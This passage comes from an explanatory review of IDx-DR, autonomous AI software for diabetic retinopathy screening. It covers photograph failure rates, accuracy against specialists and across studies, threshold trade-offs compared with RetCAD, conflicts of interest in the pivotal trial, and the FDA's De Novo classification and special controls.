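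Three people took nearly all the photographs at Karlsburg, and their success rates differed. One nurse failed to get a full set from 15.8% of 474 patients and the other from 3.3% of 212. A medical student got a full set from each of 86 patients. The software then rejected the photographs of a similar share of each operator's patients, between about 24% and 29%. Overall, 58% of the first nurse's patients got a result, compared with 73% of the second nurse's and 71% of the student's. The hospital did not assign patients to operators at random, so the first nurse may have had harder cases.

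The student's record suggests that operators learn the skill quickly and lose some of it without practice. The software rejected the photographs of 46.9% of the student's patients on the first day and none by the fourth. COVID-19 restrictions then stopped the student from using the camera for 196 days, after which the rejection rate was 18.8%. The time needed for four photographs fell from 219 seconds to 137 before the break and was 165 after it. The 86 patients were spread over these days, so each percentage is based on few people, but the pattern is plausible. Operators at a clinic that tests two or three people a month may never get enough practice.

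### Agreement with the specialist

Two days after the test, an ophthalmologist examined each patient's eyes through dilated pupils. The European version of IDx-DR grades retinopathy as none, mild, moderate or severe, which allowed a closer comparison than a yes-or-no result would. Among patients with a result, the software's grade matched the ophthalmologist's in 54.2% of cases, was more severe in 41.0% and was milder in 4.8%. When patients without a result are included, agreement falls to 34.2%.

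These figures are worse than the trial's, but they measure performance on a harder task. If the software grades a patient as mild and the doctor grades the same patient as healthy, that counts as a disagreement here, although neither grade would lead to a referral under the American threshold. Experts also disagree about where mild disease becomes moderate. For severe retinopathy, where errors matter most, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 90.5% among patients with a result. The software gave a milder grade to only two patients whom the ophthalmologist considered severe.

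The ophthalmologist's examination was also an imperfect standard. A single doctor examined each patient, and earlier studies found that doctors miss a good deal of retinopathy when they examine the eye directly. Some of the software's more severe grades may therefore have been right. But other ophthalmologists later graded the same photographs without knowing the software's grades, and they also chose a lower grade than the software in 43.6% of patients. Overdiagnosis by the software is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gap. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the system, particularly because of the false positives.

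Most of the milder grades were probably due to the photographs rather than the software. The software gave 26 patients a milder grade than the examination did, and the ophthalmologist who read the photographs also gave 23 of them a milder grade. The missing signs of disease may have been outside the area the camera covered. A quality check cannot catch this, because a sharp photograph can still leave out the diseased part of the retina.

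### Strict and lax checks

At Karlsburg, the ophthalmologists mostly agreed with the software's decisions about which images were unusable, so the high rejection rate was due to poor photographs rather than an overly strict check. Of the available images, the software rejected only 5.1% that the ophthalmologists considered good enough and accepted 2.8% that they considered unusable. A more lenient check would have produced diagnoses from images that specialists did not trust.

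A study in the Indian state of Punjab gives an example of a lenient check. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested a different company's software in a community health centre, where an optometrist photographed 343 patients without drops. The software accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 ungradable, including 21 with cataract. The software had accepted 46 of those 50, so its specificity for spotting unusable images was only 8%. None of the four eyes it rejected had a cataract.

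This system's reported imageability is higher than IDx-DR's, but it gave results for 46 eyes whose photographs trained people could not read. Specificity for retinopathy fell from 96% in an earlier test to 65% at the health centre, which led Duggal and colleagues to suspect that cataracts also caused false alarms. The company had retrained the software between the two tests, so cataracts may not be the only reason for the drop.

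Krogh and colleagues found something similar in Denmark with a third product, RetinaLyze, which looks for red spots on the retina. Staff at ten general practices photographed patients without drops, and the software rejected none of the images. Two specialists later judged 18.6% of them ungradable. Leaving out the poor images raised sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0%, but this rise rests on very few cases, since the software missed 5 of 19 diseased eyes in the full set and 3 of 15 in the smaller one.

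The staff had been trained to judge image quality themselves, but they had also heard that the software would detect poor images. A few skipped their own check and relied on the software. The camera made this easy, since it showed each photograph for two seconds and then removed it from the screen. A weak automatic check can therefore be worse than none, because people stop checking the images themselves.

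No check can avoid the trade-off, because image quality varies by degrees and the software has to use a cut-off. IDx-DR's code is not public, but Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care*, describe a comparable check in a camera made by their employer, Verily. The software estimates how likely each point in the picture is to show the retina clearly, without darkness, glare, blur or haze. It combines these estimates into one score and prompts for a new photograph if the score is below a fixed cut-off. In 343 images, the result correlated only moderately with ophthalmologists' judgement (0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The two specialists in the Danish study also disagreed with each other about the quality of one image in nine.

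Raising the image-quality cut-off leads to more retakes, more dilating drops and more referrals of healthy people, while lowering it leads to more diagnoses from pictures that may not show the disease. When the software gives no result, the operator knows at once that the test has failed and can respond. But a negative result from a poor photograph looks the same as one from a good photograph, so the patient goes home and is not screened again for a year.

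### The trade-off in numbers

In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues at Karlsburg later compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, a more permissive system from the Dutch company Thirona, which provided the RetCAD analyses free of charge. They extended the collection of patients to the end of 2023 and ran the same photographs through both systems. RetCAD gives each eye a disease score from 0 to 5 and each image a quality score from 0 to 100. When the quality score is below 25, it recommends a referral but still gives a disease score, which the researchers used.

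Of 1,716 patients, IDx-DR gave a result for 1,145 (66.7%). It rejected the photographs of 438 (25.5%), and the other 133 lacked the four photographs it needs. This requirement is a particular problem for people with only one eye. RetCAD can work with a single image and gave a score for all 1,618 patients who had at least one photograph, although it flagged 120 of them for poor image quality.

Poschkamp and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the hospital referred everyone with a positive test or without a result:

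| System | Patients with a result | Patients referred | mtmDR not referred | Severe retinopathy not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 1,145 | 900 | 18 | 2 |
| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 1,618 | 369 | 80 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 1,618 | 766 | 15 | 2 |

With IDx-DR, the hospital would refer more than half of its patients and miss few cases. Of the 900 referrals, 571 would come from missing or unusable photographs and 329 from a positive result. With RetCAD at the maker's threshold, the hospital would refer far fewer people but would miss 80 with mtmDR, including 13 with severe disease.

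When the researchers lowered the score at which RetCAD refers a patient (last row), it missed about as few cases as IDx-DR and made 134 fewer referrals. A system can therefore accept poor photographs and still be fairly safe if it refers patients on slight suspicion. However, the researchers chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, which usually makes a threshold look better than it will be elsewhere.

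The study also shows how much sensitivity can change with the treatment of missing results, even for the same software and photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues give IDx-DR a sensitivity of 90.2% among patients with a result and 52.7% among all patients. In the lower figure, every diseased patient without a result counts as a miss. If the hospital instead refers every patient without a result, as in the table, it finds 295 of the 313 people with mtmDR (94%), but specificity falls from 83% to 57%.

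Failed tests were again more common among people with the disease. From the study's figures, about 23% of patients without an IDx-DR result had mtmDR, compared with 16% of those with a result. This is a stronger indication than the trial's 10 out of 33 people that clinics should not ignore a failed test.

### Failure rates elsewhere and what clinics do about them

Other programmes have reported far fewer failures without drops. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* describes a Spanish programme that used the same camera model as IDx-DR with another company's software, EyeArt. The researchers considered 1,992 of 1,996 photographs (99.8%) gradable. In a Chinese study from late 2024, *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, 5.4% of 1,847 patients did not complete the photographs, and the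 researchers excluded 3.0% of the remaining eyes for poor quality. Those patients averaged 67 years old, so age alone does not make failure rates as high as Karlsburg's inevitable. But these studies differ in their photographers, patients and standards for a usable image, and the Punjab results show that a programme may accept a high share of images only because its check is lenient.

Room conditions also affect whether images can be graded. At the Punjab health centre, poor lighting and power problems at first left 26% of images ungradable. The team darkened a room by sealing its windows, had patients sit in it for at least two minutes so their pupils widened naturally, and improved the equipment. The share of gradable images then reached 95.6%. Darkening a room costs little compared with a camera and spares many patients dilating drops.

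In the United States, clinics that use IDx-DR have also changed their routines to get more results. *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment*, by Shou, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins Medicine, examines the characteristics of patients whose tests failed. The researchers propose "predictive dilation", in which staff use these characteristics to decide who should have drops. They expect this to be more efficient than the trial's routine, in which patients had drops only after three failed attempts. Many patients would be spared those attempts, but some would have drops they did not need.

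Stanford's programme worked on the same problem in its second year. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* that the share of patients whose photographs the software could grade rose after the clinics introduced measures to increase it.

Some tests will fail whatever the clinic does, and the clinic must then either have a person read the images or refer the patient. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes an American programme in which people read images again after the software. Human readers would have helped few patients at Karlsburg, where an ophthalmologist could grade the photographs of 1,217 people and IDx-DR could grade those of 1,145. Johns Hopkins refers patients to its eye institute after a failed or positive test, according to Leong, Wolf and colleagues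 (2026) in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*. This follows the FDA's labelling, but a patient whose test fails because of a cataract still has to make the second trip that the test was meant to avoid, even if the retina is healthy.

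## How the software reaches a diagnosis and how accurate it is

Once the photographs pass the quality check, IDx-DR reports within seconds whether the patient has mtmDR. In the trial that led to its authorisation, the software detected 87% of the people with mtmDR and gave a correct negative result to 91% of those without it. Other studies have found sensitivities from 68% to 100% and specificities from 47% to 94%. Much of this variation arises because the researchers compared the software with different standards.

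### From four photographs to one answer

The diagnostic algorithm works in two stages. In the first, separate detectors search the photographs for different kinds of damage caused by diabetes. Abràmoff and colleagues describe detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages (small bleeds) and exudates, the yellowish deposits of fat and protein that leaking vessels leave in the retina. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise a visual pattern from labelled examples. The developers trained these networks on a total of more than a million small patches of retinal images from people with and without diabetes-related damage. The microaneurysm detector is an older type that checks the image against a bank of visual features at several sizes.

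In the second stage, another, separately trained model combines the detectors' findings into a single result. A preset threshold determines whether that result is positive. The software gives one answer for the patient, not one for each eye, so damage in a single eye is enough for "mtmDR detected".

Macular edema is harder to detect this way because it is a thickening of the retina, and a flat photograph does not show thickness. Exudates are the main visible clue. If the macula swells without exudates, even an expert cannot tell from the same photographs whether edema is present.

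Neural networks mainly helped the software avoid false alarms. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*, an earlier system from the same group had a sensitivity of 96.8% but a specificity of only 59.4%. When the group added neural networks, specificity rose to 87% with no loss of sensitivity. The area under the curve, which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen person with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it, rose from 0.937 to 0.980. Both results come from stored sets of images, which are usually an easier test than a clinic.

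### The case for lesion detectors

The main alternative is a single end-to-end network, which learns to diagnose directly from the whole photograph without being explicitly programmed to recognize microaneurysms. Google researchers published the best-known example in 2016. They trained it on more than 128,000 retinal images graded by ophthalmologists, and it exceeded 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity on two sets of test images, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

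Abràmoff and colleagues prefer separate detectors partly because they expect less racial bias from them. Doctors diagnose retinopathy from the same signs in patients of every race, so a program that looks for those signs should be less likely to learn something irrelevant about the patients in its training images. This is reasonable, but the detectors also learn from examples and could still do worse on retinas that look unlike those examples. The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but the software missed only 25 people with mtmDR in the whole trial, too few to reveal anything but a large difference between groups.

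They also argue that the detectors overlap, so if one fails, another may still find enough damage for a correct result. They cite a study by Shah, Lynch and colleagues, *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*. It used adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make a program give the wrong answer. Three of its authors worked for IDx, the company behind IDx-DR, and Abràmoff was also an author. Robustness to such changes is also different from robustness to the faults clinics deal with, such as blur, glare and cataract.

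Abràmoff and colleagues also defend the algorithm as "physiologically plausible" because its design resembles the human visual system, in which particular regions of the brain respond to particular kinds of object. But a program can resemble the brain in this way and still be inaccurate.

The most useful test would compare a lesion-based system with an end-to-end network on the same patients, using the same reference standard. The trial tested only the finished product, so it does not show how much the lesion detectors contributed to its accuracy. The Google network's figures are at least as good as those of IDx-DR's laboratory predecessor, but the two groups used different graders, so these figures do not show which approach is more accurate either.

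Separate detectors make some errors easier to explain. In the trial, specificity was higher among people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that younger retinas often have a shiny inner surface, and that the software can mistake the reflections for exudates.

### How the trial worked

From January to July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Each participant had two sets of images taken in one visit. First, a newly trained operator took the photographs for IDx-DR. Then a professional photographer dilated the participant's pupils, if the operator had not already done so, and used a different camera to take four stereoscopic pairs of photographs of each eye. These pairs show depth, which helps graders see whether the retina is swollen. Together, they covered more than twice the area of retina that IDx-DR analyses. The photographer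 finished with an OCT scan of the macula.

At the reading centre in Wisconsin, three experienced readers graded the photographs on the ETDRS scale, and the majority decided the grade. To assess macular edema, readers checked the photographs for thickening or exudates close to the centre of the macula. On the OCT scans, they counted edema if the central millimetre of the retina averaged more than 300 micrometres thick. The main analysis used the photographs alone, and a second analysis added the scans.

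IDx paid for the trial, but outside contractors limited its control over the software and the data. Before the first participant enrolled, one contractor locked the algorithm so that nobody could change it. That contractor also held the images and results, and did not give the company access to them until the data were final. A second contractor managed the data and monitored the clinics. The readers in Wisconsin did not know the software's results, and nobody analysed the data partway through.

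These precautions make it unlikely that the company adjusted the software to suit the participants or discarded unfavourable results, but the study was not independent of the company. Abràmoff, who wrote the first draft of the paper, was a director, employee and shareholder of IDx and the inventor on relevant patents. James Folk and Philip Lavin helped to design the trial. Folk owned shares in IDx, and Lavin, who also analysed the data, had received consultancy fees from the company. The other two authors declared no competing interests, though all five had signed confidentiality agreements with IDx.

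### What the software found and missed

The software correctly identified 173 of the 198 people with mtmDR, an observed sensitivity of 87.4%. Of the 621 people without mtmDR, 556 tested negative, an observed specificity of 89.5%. The headline figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity come from a statistical model. The model adjusts specificity because the researchers deliberately sought out people with high blood sugar, who made up 218 of the 621 and might have been more likely to get a false positive.

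The researchers planned no such correction for sensitivity, although Innolitics's copy of the FDA's summary describes the 87.2% as corrected too. About half of the people with mtmDR (101 of 198) came from the search for high blood sugar. If their disease was more advanced than usual, and so easier to detect, sensitivity could be somewhat lower in an ordinary clinic.

The software did better with more severe disease:

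| Condition, by the reference standard | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| mtmDR, from photographs | 173 of 198 | 87.4% |
| Vision-threatening retinopathy, from photographs | 37 of 38 | 97.4% |
| Vision-threatening retinopathy, from photographs and OCT | 47 of 51 | 92.2% |
| Macular edema at the centre of the macula, from OCT | 16 of 19 | 84.2% |
| Proliferative retinopathy | 16 of 16 | 100% |

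The software also detected everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above. Of the 25 people it missed, one had macular edema visible in the photographs. The other 24 must have been at level 35, the lowest level that counts as mtmDR. These patients should have had closer follow-up, but most were probably not in immediate danger of losing their sight.

The OCT results are less reassuring. The readers in Wisconsin identified only 6 of the 19 cases of central edema from their stereoscopic photographs, so photographs of any kind seem to be a poor way to find it. IDx-DR gave a positive result for 16 of the 19 people, but it reports only mtmDR as a whole, so the positive results may have come from other damage, such as hemorrhages, rather than the swelling. A patient whose only sign of disease is a swollen macula could be much harder to detect. When the researchers added OCT to the reference standard, sensitivity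 for mtmDR fell slightly, from 87.2% to 85.9%.

### What the trial proved about sensitivity

The software's estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded 85% and 82.5%, the figures that Abràmoff and colleagues report as its endpoints. These were the performance levels they designed the trial around, after discussions with the FDA. The formal statistical tests used lower thresholds, and the researchers rejected the possibilities that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%.

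Statistical uncertainty hardly matters for specificity, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 88.3% to 92.7%, entirely above the design target. For sensitivity, the interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the software finds more than three-quarters of people with mtmDR, but it does not establish that the software finds at least 85%. A true sensitivity of 83%, for example, would fit the results, and the software would then miss 17 of every 100 people with the disease instead of 13.

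Missing data add some uncertainty. In the worst case the researchers considered, the software was wrong about all 40 participants who had no reference grade. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7% (confidence interval 76.7% to 84.2%) and specificity to 89.8%. That sensitivity is still above the 75% that the trial was designed to rule out, but the whole interval is below 85%.

The FDA's summary gives the same percentages for a different calculation, which counts 35 people without a grade and assumes that all of them had mtmDR. That assumption would add nobody to the group without the disease, so it could not change specificity. At least one of the two descriptions must be wrong, and the worst-case figures are best read as approximate. They also leave out the people for whom the software gave no result.

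### What a result means for a patient

In the trial, 72.7% of positive results were correct (173 of 238), as were 95.7% of negative results (556 of 581). These predictive values depend on the trial's high rate of mtmDR, about 24%. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 10% of whom have mtmDR, and everyone gets a result. At the trial's headline accuracy, the software would find about 87 of the 100 people with mtmDR and miss 13. It would also give false alarms to about 84 of the other 900. Only about half of the 171 people referred would have mtmDR.

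The same calculation for three rates of disease gives:

| People with mtmDR per 1,000 tested | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 88 | 33% | 99% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% | 98% |
| 190 | 166 | 24 | 75 | 69% | 97% |

The last row uses the 19% rate among trial participants whom the researchers had not sought out for high blood sugar. If the software flags a patient, a doctor who says the patient has retinopathy will often be wrong. It would be more accurate to say that the patient needs an examination.

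The FDA considered false alarms a minor risk because people with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway. That is reasonable for an individual patient, but where specialist appointments are scarce, 84 unnecessary referrals may delay care for the 87 people who need it.

The agency relied partly on repeat testing to catch missed cases, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly. Repeat testing helps mainly because the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse. If the eye has not changed, a patient whom the software misses this year will probably get another negative result next year, since almost everyone in the company's precision study got the same result all ten times.

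### Why accuracy changes with the reference standard

The software's sensitivity and specificity are measured against somebody's judgement of who has the disease, so they can change considerably with the criteria used. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device* (van der Heijden, Abramoff and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 898 people with usable photographs in the diabetes care system of the Hoorn region in the Netherlands. Three retinal specialists graded the photographs by two sets of rules. By the criteria of EURODIAB, a European diabetes study, 22 people needed referral, and the software's sensitivity was 91%. By the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale (ICDR), the five-step scale common in clinics, 73 people needed referral, and sensitivity was 68%.

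The software and the photographs were the same in both comparisons. Judging from the percentages, the software flagged roughly 160 people. About 20 of them needed referral under EURODIAB and about 50 under ICDR, so positive predictive value rose from 12% to 30% even as sensitivity fell. The ICDR rules count more people as diseased because they set a low threshold for moderate retinopathy. Microaneurysms alone are mild disease, but a single hemorrhage makes it moderate. Many of the extra cases were therefore probably near the boundary between mild and moderate, where software and specialists are most likely to disagree. Agreement among the specialists themselves was only 40% to 61% by the study's measure.

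The software's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease in the Hoorn study was about 62% to 64%, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI in diabetic retinopathy. The American trial's figure was 97.4%, but the two figures may measure different things. In the American trial, any positive result for a patient with vision-threatening disease counted as a success. The European software has a separate category for vision-threatening disease. If the Dutch researchers required that category, a patient graded as moderate would count as a miss even though the software referred them. There were also few severe cases.

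A second Dutch study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Verbraak, Abramoff and colleagues, 2019), used a later version of the software and graders at a different reading centre, which serves the Rotterdam Study, a long-running study of older people's health. The researchers photographed 1,616 people with type 2 diabetes in a primary care screening programme. Sensitivity for mtmDR was 79.4% and specificity was 93.8%. The software found every case of vision-threatening disease, but there were probably only a dozen or so cases, since the confidence interval for that result started at 77.1%. IDx funded the study, and all but one of the authors disclosed financial ties to the company, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

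### How much of the retina the graders see

The reference standard also depends on the images that graders receive. IDx-DR's laboratory predecessor had a sensitivity of 97%, ten percentage points higher than IDx-DR's in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the trial's better reference images. In the laboratory study, graders saw the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so damage outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the trial, professional photographers gave the graders sharper, wider pictures that also showed depth, while the software analysed pictures taken by newly trained staff. The trial's participants were also more like an ordinary clinic's patients than the people whose images make up a stored collection.

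Sedova, Hajdu and colleagues in Vienna tested the effect of a wider view directly in *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients* (2022). They gave 54 people the IDx-DR test and then photographed their eyes with an ultra-widefield camera, which can capture about 82% of the retina in one picture. Two retina specialists first graded only the area that the traditional ETDRS photographs cover, and by that standard the software missed nobody. When they graded the whole picture, they found a hemorrhage far out in the retina of one patient who had tested negative, and the software's sensitivity fell from 100% to 95%.

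Twelve of the 107 eyes received a more severe grade with the wider view. It is not yet clear how strongly damage in the outer retina raises a patient's risk. If the effect is large, a test that uses two 45-degree photographs of each eye has a limit that better software cannot remove.

The Vienna study also found a specificity of only 47%, as the software flagged 18 of the 34 people whom the specialists considered healthy or mildly affected. Sedova and colleagues suggest that floaters, cloudy parts of the eye or other artefacts may have looked like disease. They had excluded everyone with macular edema on an OCT scan, so edema is unlikely to explain the false alarms. The sample was small and came from a specialist hospital, and the confidence interval for specificity ran from about 30% to 65%. Sedova and colleagues nevertheless considered the accuracy sufficient for screening. They also cite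 a Spanish evaluation of 2,680 people in which IDx-DR had 100% sensitivity and 82% specificity. At least two of the Spanish evaluation's authors had worked for IDx.

### A high sensitivity with many false alarms

A larger Polish study found a similar pattern. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, the Dutch system that the Karlsburg researchers also used, on photographs of 758 patients. The reference standard for each patient was the majority decision of three graders. IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, a sensitivity of 99.3%, but flagged 191 of the 616 who did not, a specificity of 69.0%. RetCAD missed 15 patients but gave only 32 false alarms.

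The study's abstract gives positive predictive values of 48.1% for IDx-DR and 96.4% for RetCAD, but these do not match the study's tables. The correct values, calculated from the patient counts, are 42.5% and 79.9%. RetCAD's value is still much higher, though the gap is smaller than in the abstract.

The comparison favours IDx-DR in one respect, because the researchers had only photographs that its quality check had accepted. The paper does not identify the version of IDx-DR, which makes the low specificity harder to explain. Individual graders seem an unlikely cause, because a team in Poland and another in India graded different patients and specificity was about 69% with each. But both teams worked from ordinary photographs. If they missed small hemorrhages that the Wisconsin readers would have seen, some of the software's correct results would count as false alarms.

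The main results for IDx-DR so far are:

| Study | People | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues | 819 | Wide stereoscopic photographs | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| van der Heijden and colleagues | 898 | Specialists, EURODIAB rules | 91% | 84% |
| van der Heijden and colleagues | 898 | Specialists, ICDR rules | 68% | 86% |
| Verbraak and colleagues | 1,616 | Rotterdam reading centre | 79.4% | 93.8% |
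| Sedova and colleagues | 54 | Ultra-widefield, whole picture | 95% | 47% |
| Grzybowski and colleagues | 758 | Three graders, ordinary photographs | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| Poschkamp and colleagues | 1,145 | Dilated examination | 90.2% | 83.0% |

The figure for Verbraak and colleagues is the number of people they photographed. The other rows count only people with usable photographs, so none of these accuracy figures shows what happens to patients without a result. The studies also tested different versions of the software on different kinds of patients, so it would be a mistake to average or rank their results.

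### Moving the threshold

Some of the difference between IDx-DR and RetCAD may come from where each company set its threshold. Any system that gives patients a score can find more disease if it counts lower scores as positive, but it will also raise more false alarms. The Karlsburg researchers could test different thresholds with RetCAD, which reports a continuous score, but not with IDx-DR, which reports only a category.

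At the maker's threshold, a score of 2 out of 5, RetCAD had a sensitivity of 70.4% and a specificity of 93.9% among patients with a photograph. Poschkamp and colleagues found that a threshold of about 1 gave the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which weights both kinds of error equally. At that threshold, sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity was 82.7%, close to IDx-DR's 90.2% and 83.0% in its smaller group of patients. The two systems may therefore recognise disease more similarly than the Polish comparison suggests.

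The researchers recommended referring anyone with a score above 0.1, which raised sensitivity to 93.6% but lowered specificity to 69.1%. They chose this threshold because they considered missed disease worse than extra referrals. A region with few specialists might reasonably choose a higher one. About two-thirds of the scores were between 0 and 0.1, so the system had to treat almost any sign of disease as a reason for referral. The maker's threshold had performed much better in Poland, where RetCAD's sensitivity was 89.4%. The Polish graders had judged the same photographs as the software, while at Karlsburg an ophthalmologist had examined the eye itself.

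An ophthalmologist who graded only the Karlsburg photographs had a sensitivity of 78.2% and a specificity of 99.4% against the dilated examination. The doctor raised almost no false alarms but missed more than a fifth of the cases, which shows that photographs limit human readers too. IDx-DR found a larger share of the cases but raised many more false alarms. Which is better depends on how a clinic weighs missed cases against unnecessary appointments.

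### Other eye diseases

Even a perfectly accurate test for mtmDR would miss other eye diseases that a doctor might notice during a dilated examination. In the trial, the Wisconsin readers noted an enlarged cup, the hollow in the middle of the optic disc, in 11 of the 819 participants. The cup can widen when glaucoma destroys nerve fibres. IDx-DR gave five of these people a positive result and the other six a negative one. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have glaucoma, which would mean that about two people in the trial may have had glaucoma and not been referred.

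The readers also found 26 participants with drusen (pale deposits under the retina) or wasting of the cell layer that supports the retina. Both can be signs of age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. The software flagged 13 of these participants and gave the other 13 a negative result. Some of those with a negative result might have benefited from the supplements that doctors recommend to slow the disease.

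The positive results do not show that the software recognises these conditions. Some of these people may also have had retinopathy, and drusen can look like exudates. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that the numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, because they did not design the trial to measure accuracy for other diseases. They defend the test's narrow purpose by arguing that good evidence supports screening for diabetic retinopathy, but not yet for glaucoma or macular degeneration.

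The omission does little harm to someone who also sees an eye doctor regularly. But the test is most useful to people who do not, and a negative result may be the only information they get about their eyes that year. If they take "mtmDR not detected" to mean their eyes are healthy, they may put off the examination that would have found the glaucoma.

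## What the regulator required in place of a physician's check

IDx-DR misses about 13 of every 100 people with mtmDR who get a result, and no clinician checks the photographs for missed cases. The FDA accepted this when it authorised the system in 2018. It required clinical evidence, trained operators, a procedure for software updates, and a label with instructions for the clinic in place of a physician's check.

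### A device with no predecessor

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes according to risk, with the riskiest in class III. A company with a medium-risk device usually takes the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. IDx had no predicate because nobody had sold an autonomous retinal test in the United States before. A device without a predicate goes into class III automatically, whatever its risk, and usually faces a much more demanding review. The De Novo pathway avoids this by letting the FDA place a new kind of device in class I or II, as the agency explained in an order on another product (FDA, 2022). The Hospitalist describes the pathway as one for novel devices of low to moderate risk.

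IDx filed its request with the FDA on 12 January 2018. The agency gave the software Breakthrough Device status, which speeds up review (University of Iowa, 2018). It granted the request on 11 April, 89 days after the filing, placing the software in class II and creating a new category, the "retinal diagnostic software device" (21 CFR 886.1100). The formal order, FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), followed almost four years later.

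The new category made authorisation easier for later companies, which could take the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as their predicate, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorisations in the category up to July 2026, three of them for versions of IDx-DR.

The regulation covers prescription software that analyses images of the eye to screen for retinal disease. Its definition doesn't mention autonomy or the absence of a physician reader. IDx-DR's autonomy comes from the use the FDA authorised, which is to "automatically detect" more than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR). Because IDx-DR is a prescription device, the company may sell it only to a physician or on a physician's order.

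### Three risks and their controls

In the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA names three risks to patients and matches each with measures to reduce it:

| Risk | Possible harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Unnecessary further procedures | Clinical testing; software testing and hazard analysis; protocol for software changes |
| False negative | Delayed examination or treatment | The same measures, plus labelling |
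| Operator fails to provide good enough images | No result, or a result from poor images | Labelling; training; human factors testing |

The summary does not spell out the harm in the last row, but it follows from how the test works.

The measures against false positives and false negatives differ only in the labelling. This makes sense because a patient with a false positive sees a specialist, who can correct the mistake, while a patient with a false negative goes home and the mistake may last until the next test. Nobody has to check the diagnosis itself, so the label's follow-up instructions are the only measure that still protects a patient after the software has missed the disease.

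### Evidence before the sale

The FDA turned these measures into "special controls", legal conditions that apply to every product in the category. *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), gives the full list. Each company must document its algorithms, its protection against cyberattacks, and how it will handle the failure of any part of the software. It must also train operators and test whether the training works.

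In clinical testing, the company must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the conditions in which clinics will use the product, and give a confidence interval for each. It must also measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras. It cannot treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. A person's two eyes tend to have similar disease, so a study that counted 800 eyes as if they belonged to 800 people would make its results look more certain than they are.

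The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. The targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity applied to IDx-DR's own trial, and the FDA could accept different ones for another product. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) found no guidance in the literature on how accurate an autonomous eye examination should be. The paper suggests weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm, asking patients what they prefer, and having an expert panel agree on a threshold. Three of its authors worked at the FDA, but the paper does not represent the agency's views.

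However, experts can ask for the impossible. In one survey the paper cites, 80% of paediatricians wanted a strep throat test with at least 95% sensitivity, which no feasible test could reach. The paper also compares autonomous tests with ophthalmologists, whose sensitivity it puts at "33% or 34%". It leaves out the 73% from a third study that Abràmoff had cited in the trial paper, and this omission makes the software's advantage look more certain than it is.

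None of the special controls requires the company to keep measuring accuracy once clinics are using the product. Device manufacturers must report harmful events to the FDA, but a missed case of retinopathy is easy to overlook. The patient feels well, and a specialist who finds the disease two years later may not know that the patient had the test, or whether the disease was present at the time.

Abramoff and colleagues discuss comparing results from ordinary clinics with the reference standard used in the original trial. They point out that every monitored patient would then need the extra photographs and expert grading, which would make the test much less convenient.

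### Changing the software

An update can alter which patients the software flags, so the accuracy measured in the trial may no longer apply. The FDA therefore required a protocol that defines how large a change must be to require a new 510(k). The company can make smaller changes without asking the agency first. The public summary does not include the limits.

The FDA has cleared two later versions of IDx-DR. The first, cleared in June 2021, mainly changed the operator's screen. The company moved step-by-step instructions from a reference guide to the screen and added a training mode and better feedback on image quality. According to Innolitics, the company supplied no new clinical data because it believed the changes did not affect clinical performance. It did test whether people who had never used the program could still take four good photographs.

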